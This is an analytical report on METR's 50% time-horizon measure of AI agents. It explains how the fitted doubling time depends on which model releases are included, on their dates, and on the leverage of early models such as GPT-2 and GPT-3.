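# How the fitted growth rate of AI agent time horizons depends on particular model releases

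## How does a set of model releases become a doubling time?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them issue commands, edit files and keep working over many steps. In March 2025, its researchers proposed measuring agents by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which they estimate that a model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has one of about five hours. METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, fits a straight line through the points, and uses the line's slope to calculate how many days the horizon takes to double.

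Forecasts depend on this doubling time much more than on the horizon of any one model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, and a working month of 167 hours is about eight doublings above that. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1. If the true horizons were all half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. The doubling time comes from the slope of a fitted line, which is calculated in two stages.

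### From attempts at tasks to a time horizon

The tasks come from three collections. METR's first suite, TH1 (March 2025), had 170 tasks, and the revised suite, TH1.1 (January 2026), has 228.

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions): 66 one-step tasks that take people about 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks): problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from about a minute to 30 hours, 97 of them in TH1 and 157 in TH1.1.
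- RE-Bench: research engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours, seven of them in TH1 and five in TH1.1.

METR sets the length of most tasks by timing skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, whom it pays to do them. According to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have no prior context for the task, so their times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the code. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Kwa and colleagues preferred this to the ordinary mean because it predicts model performance better. For 21 HCAST tasks they had no human times and used researchers'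 estimates instead. Estimates matter more for the longest tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more.

Next, each model attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current practice. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score people had reached after seven to nine hours.

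A model now has a success rate on each of a couple of hundred tasks, and the rate tends to fall as the tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that the model completes the task, and $t$ is the length of the task in human time. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. If a task is exactly as long as $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The steepness $\beta$ determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

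Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability $p$:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), which makes the curve quite shallow. A model with that $\beta$ and a one-hour 50% horizon would pass 80% of its attempts at 12-minute tasks, 23% at four-hour tasks and 14% at eight-hour tasks.

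METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of near-variants, such as crosswords of different sizes. To keep large families from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as four tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that the calculation is separate for every model. A new release therefore doesn't change the horizons of older models, and it can change the doubling time only by adding a point to the data that the line is fitted to.

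METR has since changed how it fits the curve once. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which METR now describes as a mistake. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

People misread the resulting number in several ways. It refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended or how long it spends on a task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Models can also complete tasks longer than their horizons. Kwa and colleagues put o3, an OpenAI model of April 2025, at 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, introduces the horizon as the longest task a model can do, before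 giving the method correctly. Succeeding "half the time" also doesn't mean having an even chance on each task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon can therefore shift noticeably if a few tasks move from one group to another. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

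### From time horizons to a slope

In the second stage each model shrinks to a single point with two coordinates. One is the release date, by which Kwa and colleagues mean the day the developer first publicly announced the model. The other is the logarithm of the horizon. Through these points METR fits a straight line by ordinary least squares:

$$\log h_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i$$

The subscript $i$ picks out a model, $x_i$ is its release date counted in days, $a$ sets the height of the line and $b$ is its slope. The term $e_i$ is the vertical gap between the point and the line. Least squares means choosing $a$ and $b$ so that the sum of the squared gaps is as small as possible, and for the slope this has an exact solution:

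$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(\log h_i-\overline{\log h})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The bars stand for averages over all the models in the fit.

This formula doesn't account for how precisely METR measured each horizon, so a horizon that could plausibly be off by a factor of two is treated the same as one measured to within ten percent. Kwa and colleagues also tried a weighted regression and reported that weighting made little difference to the fit.

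The paper fits a straight line to time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to exponential growth. The exponential accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon, while the linear and hyperbolic alternatives fit poorly. More flexible curves would fit the points more closely, but with only 12 frontier models in the original fit, the authors thought a third or fourth parameter would mostly fit noise. The early part of an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot show where the ceiling is until growth visibly slows.

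The doubling time follows from the slope in one step. Along the fitted line the horizon on day $x$ is $e^{a+bx}$. Waiting $T$ more days multiplies it by $e^{bT}$, and the horizon has doubled when $e^{bT}=2$. Hence

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Suppose the slope is 0.00335 per day, which means that the horizon grows by about a third of one percent daily. Then $T$ is 0.693 divided by 0.00335, or 207 days, and over a year the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4. A steeper slope gives a shorter doubling time. (With base-2 logarithms the slope would already be in doublings per day, and $T$ would be simply $1/b$.)

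### The points on the chart

The table lists the main releases with their horizons on both suites. Brackets show 95% intervals, which METR gets by resampling tasks and attempts. Most of the values with intervals come from the comparison METR published with TH1.1. The release dates and the remaining TH1 values come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's first data set.

| Model | Release date | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
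|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | 2.4 s | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 s | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 36.3 s | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 6.4 min | 4 min |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.7 min | 11 min |
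| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 22.0 min | 19 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 Oct 2024 | 29.6 min | 20 min |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 41.1 min | 38 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

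In the table, the TH1.1 horizons of the 2024 models are rounded to the minute. GPT-4o's comes from a side test in which METR ran three models on the new tasks with both its old and its new evaluation software, and the table gives the result from the new software. The TH1.1 values with intervals predate the March 2026 correction, so the latest models' horizons would now be somewhat lower. The paper's own figure for o3, 110 minutes, falls between the values in the two columns.

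The release dates are much more certain than the time horizons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists most of the same models and gives different dates for two of them, o1 (17 December 2024) and Claude 3 Opus (29 February 2024). A twelve-day shift is tiny in a series that spans 2,475 days.

The first three rows have no TH1.1 value because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. To keep a trend that reaches back to 2019, METR combined the two columns into the stitched series, which uses TH1 horizons for the three oldest models and TH1.1 horizons from GPT-4 onward.

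In the current version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That is growth by a factor of 3.4 per year, with a range of 2.9 to 4.6. Adding later models shortened the estimate slightly. By January 2026, METR had 17 frontier releases on TH1 and a doubling time of 195.8 days, and the stitched series gave 196.5 days.

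The agreement is a bit surprising, because the later GPT-4 lost more than half of its horizon between the two suites and GPT-5 gained more than half, yet the doubling time changed by less than a day. Simple arithmetic on the table suggests why one should examine the points separately to see which ones determine the fitted line. Between the first and last rows of the stitched series, the horizon grows from 2.4 seconds to 320 minutes, a factor of 8,000 or about 13 doublings, in 2,475 days. These two points alone give 191 days per doubling, within six days of the result from the full regression. If the first GPT-4 replaces GPT-2 as the starting point and the end point stays the same, the horizon doubles about six and a half times in 986 days, or once every 151 days.

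## Which releases enter the fit, and how much does each one weigh?

### METR's rule for frontier releases

METR measures more models than it uses for the trend. By January 2026 it had TH1 horizons for 33 models, but it fitted its line to only the 17 it counted as state of the art. On TH1.1 it counted 11 out of 14. METR announced these totals without naming the models, but we can reproduce both by counting each release whose TH1 horizon is longer than that of every earlier release.

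Seventeen releases set a record on TH1. In date order, they are GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, the two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4 (time horizon of 109 minutes), Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes), GPT-5 (138 minutes), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5. METR had re-run 11 of them on TH1.1.

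So METR probably used TH1 to decide which releases counted and kept those labels for TH1.1. Claude 3 Opus would have set a record on TH1.1 but not on TH1. On TH1, its horizon is 6.4 minutes, less than the 8.5 minutes of the GPT-4 version released four months earlier. On TH1.1, its horizon is about 4 minutes, against 3.6 for that GPT-4 version, and including it would have brought the count to 12. These differences are far smaller than the measurement error (the 95% interval for that GPT-4 version on TH1 runs from 4 to 16 minutes), so whether a release counts can depend on chance.

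The stitched series therefore has 14 points, the three oldest models and 11 later ones. An ordinary least-squares fit to the rounded dates and horizons in the table above gives a doubling time of 197 days without Claude 3 Opus, whose inclusion is doubtful, and 198 days with it. METR's figure is 196.5 days.

All the refits below are this report's own calculations from these inputs, not METR's results. The inputs predate the March 2026 correction. Cutting the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 20%, the largest reduction METR reported, would lengthen the doubling time by about three and a half days.

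METR never measures some models. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because METR has to get access to the model, choose the software that gives it tools, launch about a thousand runs, restart the ones that break, and have several people review any run in which the model may have cheated. METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and it warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the list still had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

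Such a gap can also let a slightly weaker model released later count as a record, if the unmeasured model would have set one. This is a small concern for the trend since 2019, because dropping any one release since 2023 changes the doubling time by at most about seven days.

### Choosing the date

The date assigned to each model is also a choice. METR uses the first public announcement, and for most models the possible dates differ by only days or weeks. OpenAI's o3 is harder to date because OpenAI showed a model by that name on 20 December 2024, then released what appears to have been a different model under the same name on 16 April 2025. METR measured the April model and uses the April date, which fits its rule if the two models are different. Dating o3 by name alone would put the point 117 days earlier.

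The date assigned to o3 strongly affects comparisons between neighbouring releases. From o1 to o3 the horizon rose from 38 to 121 minutes, or 1.7 doublings. That is one doubling every 79 days if o3 is dated to April, but one every nine days if it is dated to December, 15 days after o1. The date also affects how exceptional o3 looks. Kwa and colleagues found that it lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). On the stitched series, its horizon is 2.2 times the fitted value for April and 3.3 times the fitted value for December.

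The slope of the whole line hardly changes. Moving o3 to December shortens the doubling time from 196.8 to 196.2 days.

GPT-2's date matters much more. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, the date in METR's data, but held back the full-size model until 5 November. Using the later date would shorten the doubling time to 183 days. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent in performance. METR pairs these scores with the original models' release dates.

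### Does the selection produce the straight line?

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's trend may be partly an artefact. It says that METR adds models to the plot only when it expects them to push the frontier, and that developers are training for the kinds of task in the suite. It argues that these practices, combined with the assumption of a logistic curve, produce a steady doubling time "almost tautologically".

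The description of METR's habits is too strong, since 16 of the 33 models on TH1 set no record. METR measured them but left them out of the fit. The fit does use only records, so the series it is based on cannot go down. Using only records also favours lucky measurements, because a model can enter the fit by good luck or be left out by bad luck.

Stalls are also hard to see in such a series. If no release beats the record for a year, METR has no new point to add and the fitted line stays where it is. Suppose the next record after Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes had been 330 minutes in November 2026. Adding that point would lengthen the doubling time fitted since 2019 from 197 days to only 199, even though the horizon had barely moved for a year.

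Selection still cannot explain most of the growth. The horizon rises by a factor of 8,000 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the uncertainty on a single model is often about a factor of two in each direction. Luck also has less effect on which model sets a record than the wide intervals suggest, because the ranking changes less than the individual values do. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors of different models are highly correlated, since an easier or harder sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

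The rule also does not determine how quickly records arrive. On the stitched series, the record rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes in the 14 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then from 5 to 320 minutes, or six doublings, over the next 18 months. This bend in the points shows that the selection of models does not guarantee a straight line.

METR measured three models on TH1.1 but left them out of the fit: Claude 3 Opus (4 minutes), GPT-4 Turbo of 9 April 2024 (about 3 minutes) and Claude Opus 4 of 22 May 2025 (101 minutes). With all three included, the doubling time is still 197 days. This is a mild test, since all three were fairly close to the frontier. A fit through every cheap or small model would measure something different, because it would mix the progress of the best models with the variety of what developers choose to sell.

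The part of the argument about the logistic curve is weaker. The post's author took each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, assumed the same steepness of 0.7 for every model, and recovered much the same exponential trend without looking at individual tasks. A METR employee, replying to the post in a personal capacity, then replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth. Another commenter estimated the horizons by local regression, which doesn't assume any particular curve, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. After this the author came to think the logistic fit didn't matter.

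The METR employee attributes the trend to task lengths that are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw model scores that have been rising at a roughly steady rate. The spread of task lengths results from how METR built the suite, but the steady rise in scores is a finding about models and could have turned out otherwise. The author guessed that the trend would have failed if overall accuracy had not improved for several months.

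Another reply to *How to game the METR plot* stresses that the trend rests on six years of models and on replications with other data. One replication, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use by agents. METR reports similar exponential trends at very different absolute horizons, but cautions that much of the data is less robust than its own. The replications are good evidence that the exponential trend isn't an artifact of METR's particular tasks. They do less to address the worry about selection, because plotting the leading models on another benchmark involves the same selection.

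### How much pull each date has

Even if every release belongs in the fit, they don't all have the same pull on the slope. In least squares, a point far from the average date can tilt the line much more than a point near it, in the way that pushing on the end of a seesaw has more effect than pushing near the middle. Leverage measures this. Statisticians usually write it as $h$, but $h$ already stands for the time horizon, so here it is $\ell$:

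$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}, \qquad S_{xx}=\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of releases, and $S_{xx}$, the sum of their squared distances from the average release date, is the denominator of the slope formula. The leverage formula doesn't include the horizons, so one can calculate a model's leverage before measuring its horizon.

In the stitched series $n$ is 14 and the average date is 9 November 2023. It falls so late because 11 of the 14 releases came out in 2023 or afterwards. $S_{xx}$ is 6.91 million square days. GPT-2 came out 1,729 days before the average date, and the square of 1,729 is 2.99 million. Its leverage is

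$$\ell_{\text{GPT-2}} = \frac{1}{14} + \frac{2.99}{6.91} \approx 0.07 + 0.43 = 0.50$$

GPT-2's leverage of 0.50 means that if METR doubled its estimate of GPT-2's horizon and changed nothing else, the fitted line at February 2019 would rise by half a doubling. Leverage ranges from $1/n$, for a point exactly at the average date, to 1, for a point that the line must pass through whatever its value.

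The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, because the line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. With 14 releases, the average leverage is 0.14. GPT-2 has about 0.5, three and a half times the average, and GPT-3 has 0.30, about twice the average. Together they account for 40% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest leverage among the recent models, at 0.15, which is about average.

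The early models dominate the slope even more than they dominate the fit as a whole. The $1/n$ in the formula relates to the height of the line, and the rest relates to its slope. GPT-2 supplies 43% of $S_{xx}$ and GPT-3 another 23%, so these two models contribute about two thirds of the information about the slope that comes from the spread of dates.

Kwa and colleagues deliberately sought this leverage. At first they had horizons for nine models released in 2023 and 2024, measured only on the longer tasks. The fitted doubling time was about six months, with very wide error bars, or about three months using only the 2024 models. They concluded that no extrapolation from so short a period would be robust. They then extended the trend line further back by writing the SWAA tasks, which are short enough for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to pass some of them.

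As a way to gain precision this works very well. The standard error of a fitted slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}$$

where $s$ is the typical scatter of the points around the line. Without the three oldest models, $S_{xx}$ falls from 6.91 million to 0.80 million. With the same scatter, the slope would be almost three times as uncertain. However, the formula assumes that a single straight line describes the whole period from 2019 on. If growth was slower at first and then sped up, the early models make the estimate of an average rate very precise, and that average need not be the rate in any particular year.

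### What happens when a release is left out

High leverage gives a point the opportunity to move the line, but a point that already lies on the line doesn't use it. Influence is the change in slope when one removes the point and fits the line again. It depends on the leverage and on $e_i$, the point's vertical distance from the line:

$$b_{(-i)} = b - \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})\,e_i}{S_{xx}\,(1-\ell_i)}$$

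Here $b$ is the slope with all the points and $b_{(-i)}$ is the slope without model $i$. With logarithms to base 2, $b$ is 0.00508 doublings per day. GPT-2 lies 1.00 doublings above the line and 1,729 days before the average date. Removing it raises the slope by $1729 \times 1.00 / (6.91\text{ million} \times 0.50)$, or about 0.00050. The new slope is 0.00558 doublings per day, or one doubling every 179 days.

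Dividing by $1-\ell_i$ corrects for the way a high-leverage point pulls the line towards itself and so looks closer to the trend than it should. GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds is twice what the line through all 14 releases gives for its date, but four times the 0.6 seconds given by the line through the other 13.

The next table gives the same calculation for every release in the stitched series. The third column compares each measured horizon with the line fitted to all 14 points.

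| Release | Leverage | Measured horizon compared with the line | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 2.0 times higher | 179 days |
| GPT-3 | 0.30 | 1.4 times higher | 192 days |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 1.7 times lower | 200 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.08 | 1.1 times lower | 197 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.07 | 2.4 times lower | 197 days |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 3.4 times lower | 195 days |
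| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 0.08 | 1.8 times lower | 196 days |
| o1-preview | 0.09 | 1.4 times lower | 196 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 0.09 | 1.5 times lower | 196 days |
| o1 | 0.09 | 1.1 times higher | 197 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.10 | 1.3 times higher | 198 days |
| o3 | 0.11 | 2.2 times higher | 201 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 2.6 times higher | 203 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.15 | 2.6 times higher | 204 days |

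GPT-4o is further from the fitted line than any other model, but removing it changes the doubling time by only two days, because it came out just six months after the average release date. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is also well below the line, but it came out three days before the average date, so it lowers the line and has almost no effect on the slope. GPT-2 is closer to the line than either of them, and removing it shortens the doubling time by 18 days.

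No single removal in the table changes the doubling time by more than a tenth, but testing one release at a time can overstate how robust the trend is when two extreme points have similar effects on the line. GPT-3 has the second-highest leverage, yet removing it changes the doubling time by only five days, because GPT-2 keeps the line in nearly the same position. If GPT-2 is removed first, GPT-3 has a similar effect, and its leverage rises to 0.60. Removing both shortens the doubling time by 50 days, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects.

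| Releases removed | Releases left | Doubling time | Oldest release left, with its leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 197 days | GPT-2, 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 13 | 179 days | GPT-3, 0.60 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 12 | 147 days | GPT-3.5, 0.54 |
| GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 11 | 130 days | GPT-4 (March 2023), 0.49 |

METR's own figure for the releases since 2023 is 130.8 days, so rounding the inputs changes the result by about a day here. At every stage the oldest remaining release has a leverage of 0.49 to 0.60, or roughly 25% to 30% of the total of 2. In the fit from 2023, that release is the first GPT-4. The oldest release has this much leverage partly because METR's frontier releases are sparse at the start of the period and crowded at the end, so the first point tends to be isolated whatever the starting date.

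METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on TH1 runs from 162 to 223 days. Leaving out GPT-2 gives a doubling time of 179 days, which is within the interval. Leaving out both GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the 14 releases, gives 147 days, which is below it. The interval doesn't reflect the choice of models, because it comes from resampling only tasks and attempts.

*Think Fast* (2026) reports the same kind of check for a related measure, the time horizon of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling time is 327 days without GPT-4 (95% interval 151 to 599) and 427 days without GPT-3.5 (149 to 971). The paper calls the result robust to the removal of any individual model because the wider error bars still contain the headline estimate. This is a weak test, since an interval from five months to more than two and a half years would contain almost any plausible answer.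 METR's long trend is quite stable by comparison when a single release is removed, and is weak only when the early models are removed together.

### Why the early models lengthen the doubling time

Writing the least-squares slope as a weighted average makes the effect of the early models easier to see. The fitted line always passes through the centre of the data, which in the stitched series is at 9 November 2023 and 8.8 minutes. The slope of the fit is a weighted average of the slopes of the 14 lines that connect this centre to each data point. Each line's weight is proportional to the square of the number of days between its data point and the centre.

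The line from the centre back to GPT-2 has a doubling time of 222 days and a weight of 43%, and the line back to GPT-3 has a doubling time of 214 days and a weight of 23%. The lines forward to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have much shorter doubling times, 144 and 139 days, but weights of only 8% and 6%. Because the recent models weigh so much less, the fitted doubling time of 197 days is closer to the GPT-2 and GPT-3 values.

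Including the two oldest models lengthens the fitted doubling time because their horizons are longer than the later trend predicts. A line through the 11 releases since 2023, extended backwards, gives 11 seconds for GPT-3.5, compared with METR's estimate of 36 seconds. It gives a third of a second for GPT-3, compared with 8.9 seconds, and 0.03 seconds for GPT-2, compared with 2.4 seconds. GPT-2 is about 90 times above the later line. Because the starting point is higher, the horizon grew less by 2025, and a single straight line through all the releases is flatter. If GPT-2 had been below the later line, including it would have shortened the doubling time.

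Kwa and colleagues made a similar comparison in their original paper. They fitted a line to the 2023 to 2025 models on the longer tasks, extended it back to 2019, and compared it with the fit to all the models. The doubling times were 172 and 207 days, a difference they judged to be within the margin of error. On the stitched series, the corresponding doubling times are 130 and 197 days, so the recent trend agrees less well with the early models than it did in their data.

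One possible explanation is that growth sped up. The third column of the long table shows the first two models above the line, the seven from GPT-3.5 to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet below it, and the last five above it. Points on an upward-bending curve would form these three groups, but points scattered at random around a straight line usually would not.

The other explanation is that the published horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are too long. The shortest task in the suite takes a person about a second, so METR could not have measured an expected horizon of 0.03 seconds even if that value were right. The reliability of the published values for the early models is a separate question that depends on the short tasks and on how METR scored those models.

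The fit can't show which explanation is right. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* modelled the task results and the trend together and tried curves of several shapes. They fit the past data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. An upward bend in the points is therefore compatible with several histories, and the meaning of the 197 days depends on which one is correct. If growth was exponential throughout, 197 days is a precise estimate of one constant rate, and recent models are above the trend. If growth sped up around 2024, it averages a slow period and a fast one, with most of the weight on two models from 2019 and 2020.

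## How solid are the horizons given to GPT-2 and GPT-3?

The fit since 2019 gets about two thirds of its information about the slope from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and METR had to write new tasks before it could measure either of them. METR's first fit used only the longer tasks and had very wide error bars. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes this to the fit's short span, two years and about five doublings, and to having only two models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4. Adding older models would not have helped, because GPT-3 fails all of the shortest HCAST tasks, which take a person about a minute.

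### Tasks that take seconds

SWAA, the set METR wrote to fill this gap, has five families of tasks. Three are multiple choice: picking a file with a given property, deciding which team should investigate an alert, and choosing how to respond to a request. In one question, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one option is credentials.txt. In the other two, the model fills in a blank, either a single word of code or the answer to a simple sum.

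Benchmarks of short tasks already existed, such as LAMBADA (predicting a word in a passage) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Kwa and colleagues wrote their own because they wanted to test steps that occur in real software work and in their longer tasks.

Anyone who writes tasks to measure particular models can tilt the result, even without meaning to. To guard against this, a preliminary set of 71 tasks was written without running any model on them, and the prompt was developed on separate practice tasks. Tasks that more than one human tester had failed were then removed, which left 66. This filter used only human results, so it could not favour one model over another.

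The blinding did not cover task length. The researchers wanted to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they aimed mostly at tasks of 2 to 15 seconds. A model that passes some of these tasks and fails others will almost inevitably get a horizon of a few seconds. GPT-2's score could have been higher or lower, but its horizon could hardly have been a tenth of a second or ten minutes.

METR also timed people differently for the SWAA tasks, because its usual setup adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt, too much overhead for timing a two-second task. METR employees did the tasks in a custom web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Four people did each multiple-choice task, with one guess each, and three did each fill-in task, with unlimited tries.

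People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, compared with 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR uses only successful attempts to set task lengths, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if many people give up or fail. This bias is a concern for the longest tasks but hardly matters for SWAA.

### The scores behind the horizons

The horizons of the three oldest models come from the following success rates. The first GPT-4 is included for comparison.

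| Model METR ran | Release it represents | Score on SWAA | Score on HCAST | Horizon on TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 40% | not run, counted as 0% | 2.4 s |
| davinci-002 | GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 s |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 36.3 s |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 5.4 min |

From GPT-4 onwards, every SWAA score that Kwa and colleagues report is between 97% and 100%, so SWAA barely distinguishes the later models. HCAST can't distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-3. METR has therefore in effect measured the two ends of its trend with different sets of tasks, and the slope since 2019 depends on whether a second of human time represents the same difficulty in both sets.

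The 66 tasks give only a rough measurement. If they were independent, GPT-2's score of 40% would have a 95% interval of about 28% to 52%. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 lets us convert that interval into a range of horizons. The odds of success (passes divided by failures) rise from 0.67 for GPT-2 to 1.86 for GPT-3, a factor of 2.8, while the horizon grows by a factor of 3.7. This gives a steepness $\beta$ of about 0.78, at which GPT-2's horizon is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. The real uncertainty is larger, because there are only five families of tasks and tasks within a family resemble each other.

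### What an error of a factor of two would do

An error of a factor of two in GPT-2's horizon is therefore quite possible. Its effect on the slope follows from the least-squares formula. Doubling a horizon adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm, so the slope changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{S_{xx}}$$

Doubling GPT-2's horizon changes the slope by −1,729 divided by 6.91 million, or −0.00025 doublings per day. The slope falls from 0.00508 to 0.00483, and the doubling time rises from 197 to 207 days. Halving GPT-2's horizon instead gives a doubling time of 188 days. The table shows the same calculation for the other early models.

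| Horizon changed | Doubling time if the horizon is half as long | Doubling time if it is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 188 days | 207 days |
| GPT-3 | 190 days | 204 days |
| GPT-3.5 | 194 days | 200 days |
| All three | 179 days | 219 days |

The last row matters because the errors are probably related. If SWAA tasks are easier for models than their length suggests, all three horizons are too long. A twofold error in all three moves the doubling time by about 20 days, only a tenth of its value.

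### Where the measurements could be wrong

GPT-2 never attempted the longer tasks because it can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's agent software. Kwa and colleagues instead assigned it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They justify this by noting that davinci-002, a far more capable model, actually scored zero, and they report that leaving out GPT-2's assumed zeros has a negligible effect on all their results. This is convincing, since GPT-2 fails most tasks that take two to fifteen seconds and so would not fix a bug that takes a professional ten minutes.

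The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are harder to check. OpenAI's general claim that they are equivalent to the originals doesn't establish that they would get the same scores on 66 particular questions. If davinci-002 has twice the horizon of the original GPT-3, correcting the error would shorten the doubling time by seven days. Correcting the same error for GPT-3.5 would shorten it by only three days.

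Guessing inflates the early scores too. A model that picks at random is right 25% of the time on a question with four options, but random output will almost never complete an HCAST task. The number of attempts gives a rough estimate of how many tasks are multiple choice. With four people on each multiple-choice task and three on each of the others, 249 attempts would mean 51 multiple-choice tasks if the count covers the final 66 tasks, or 36 if it covers all 71 preliminary ones. If all the multiple-choice tasks had four options, guessing would score about 13% to 19% on the whole set.

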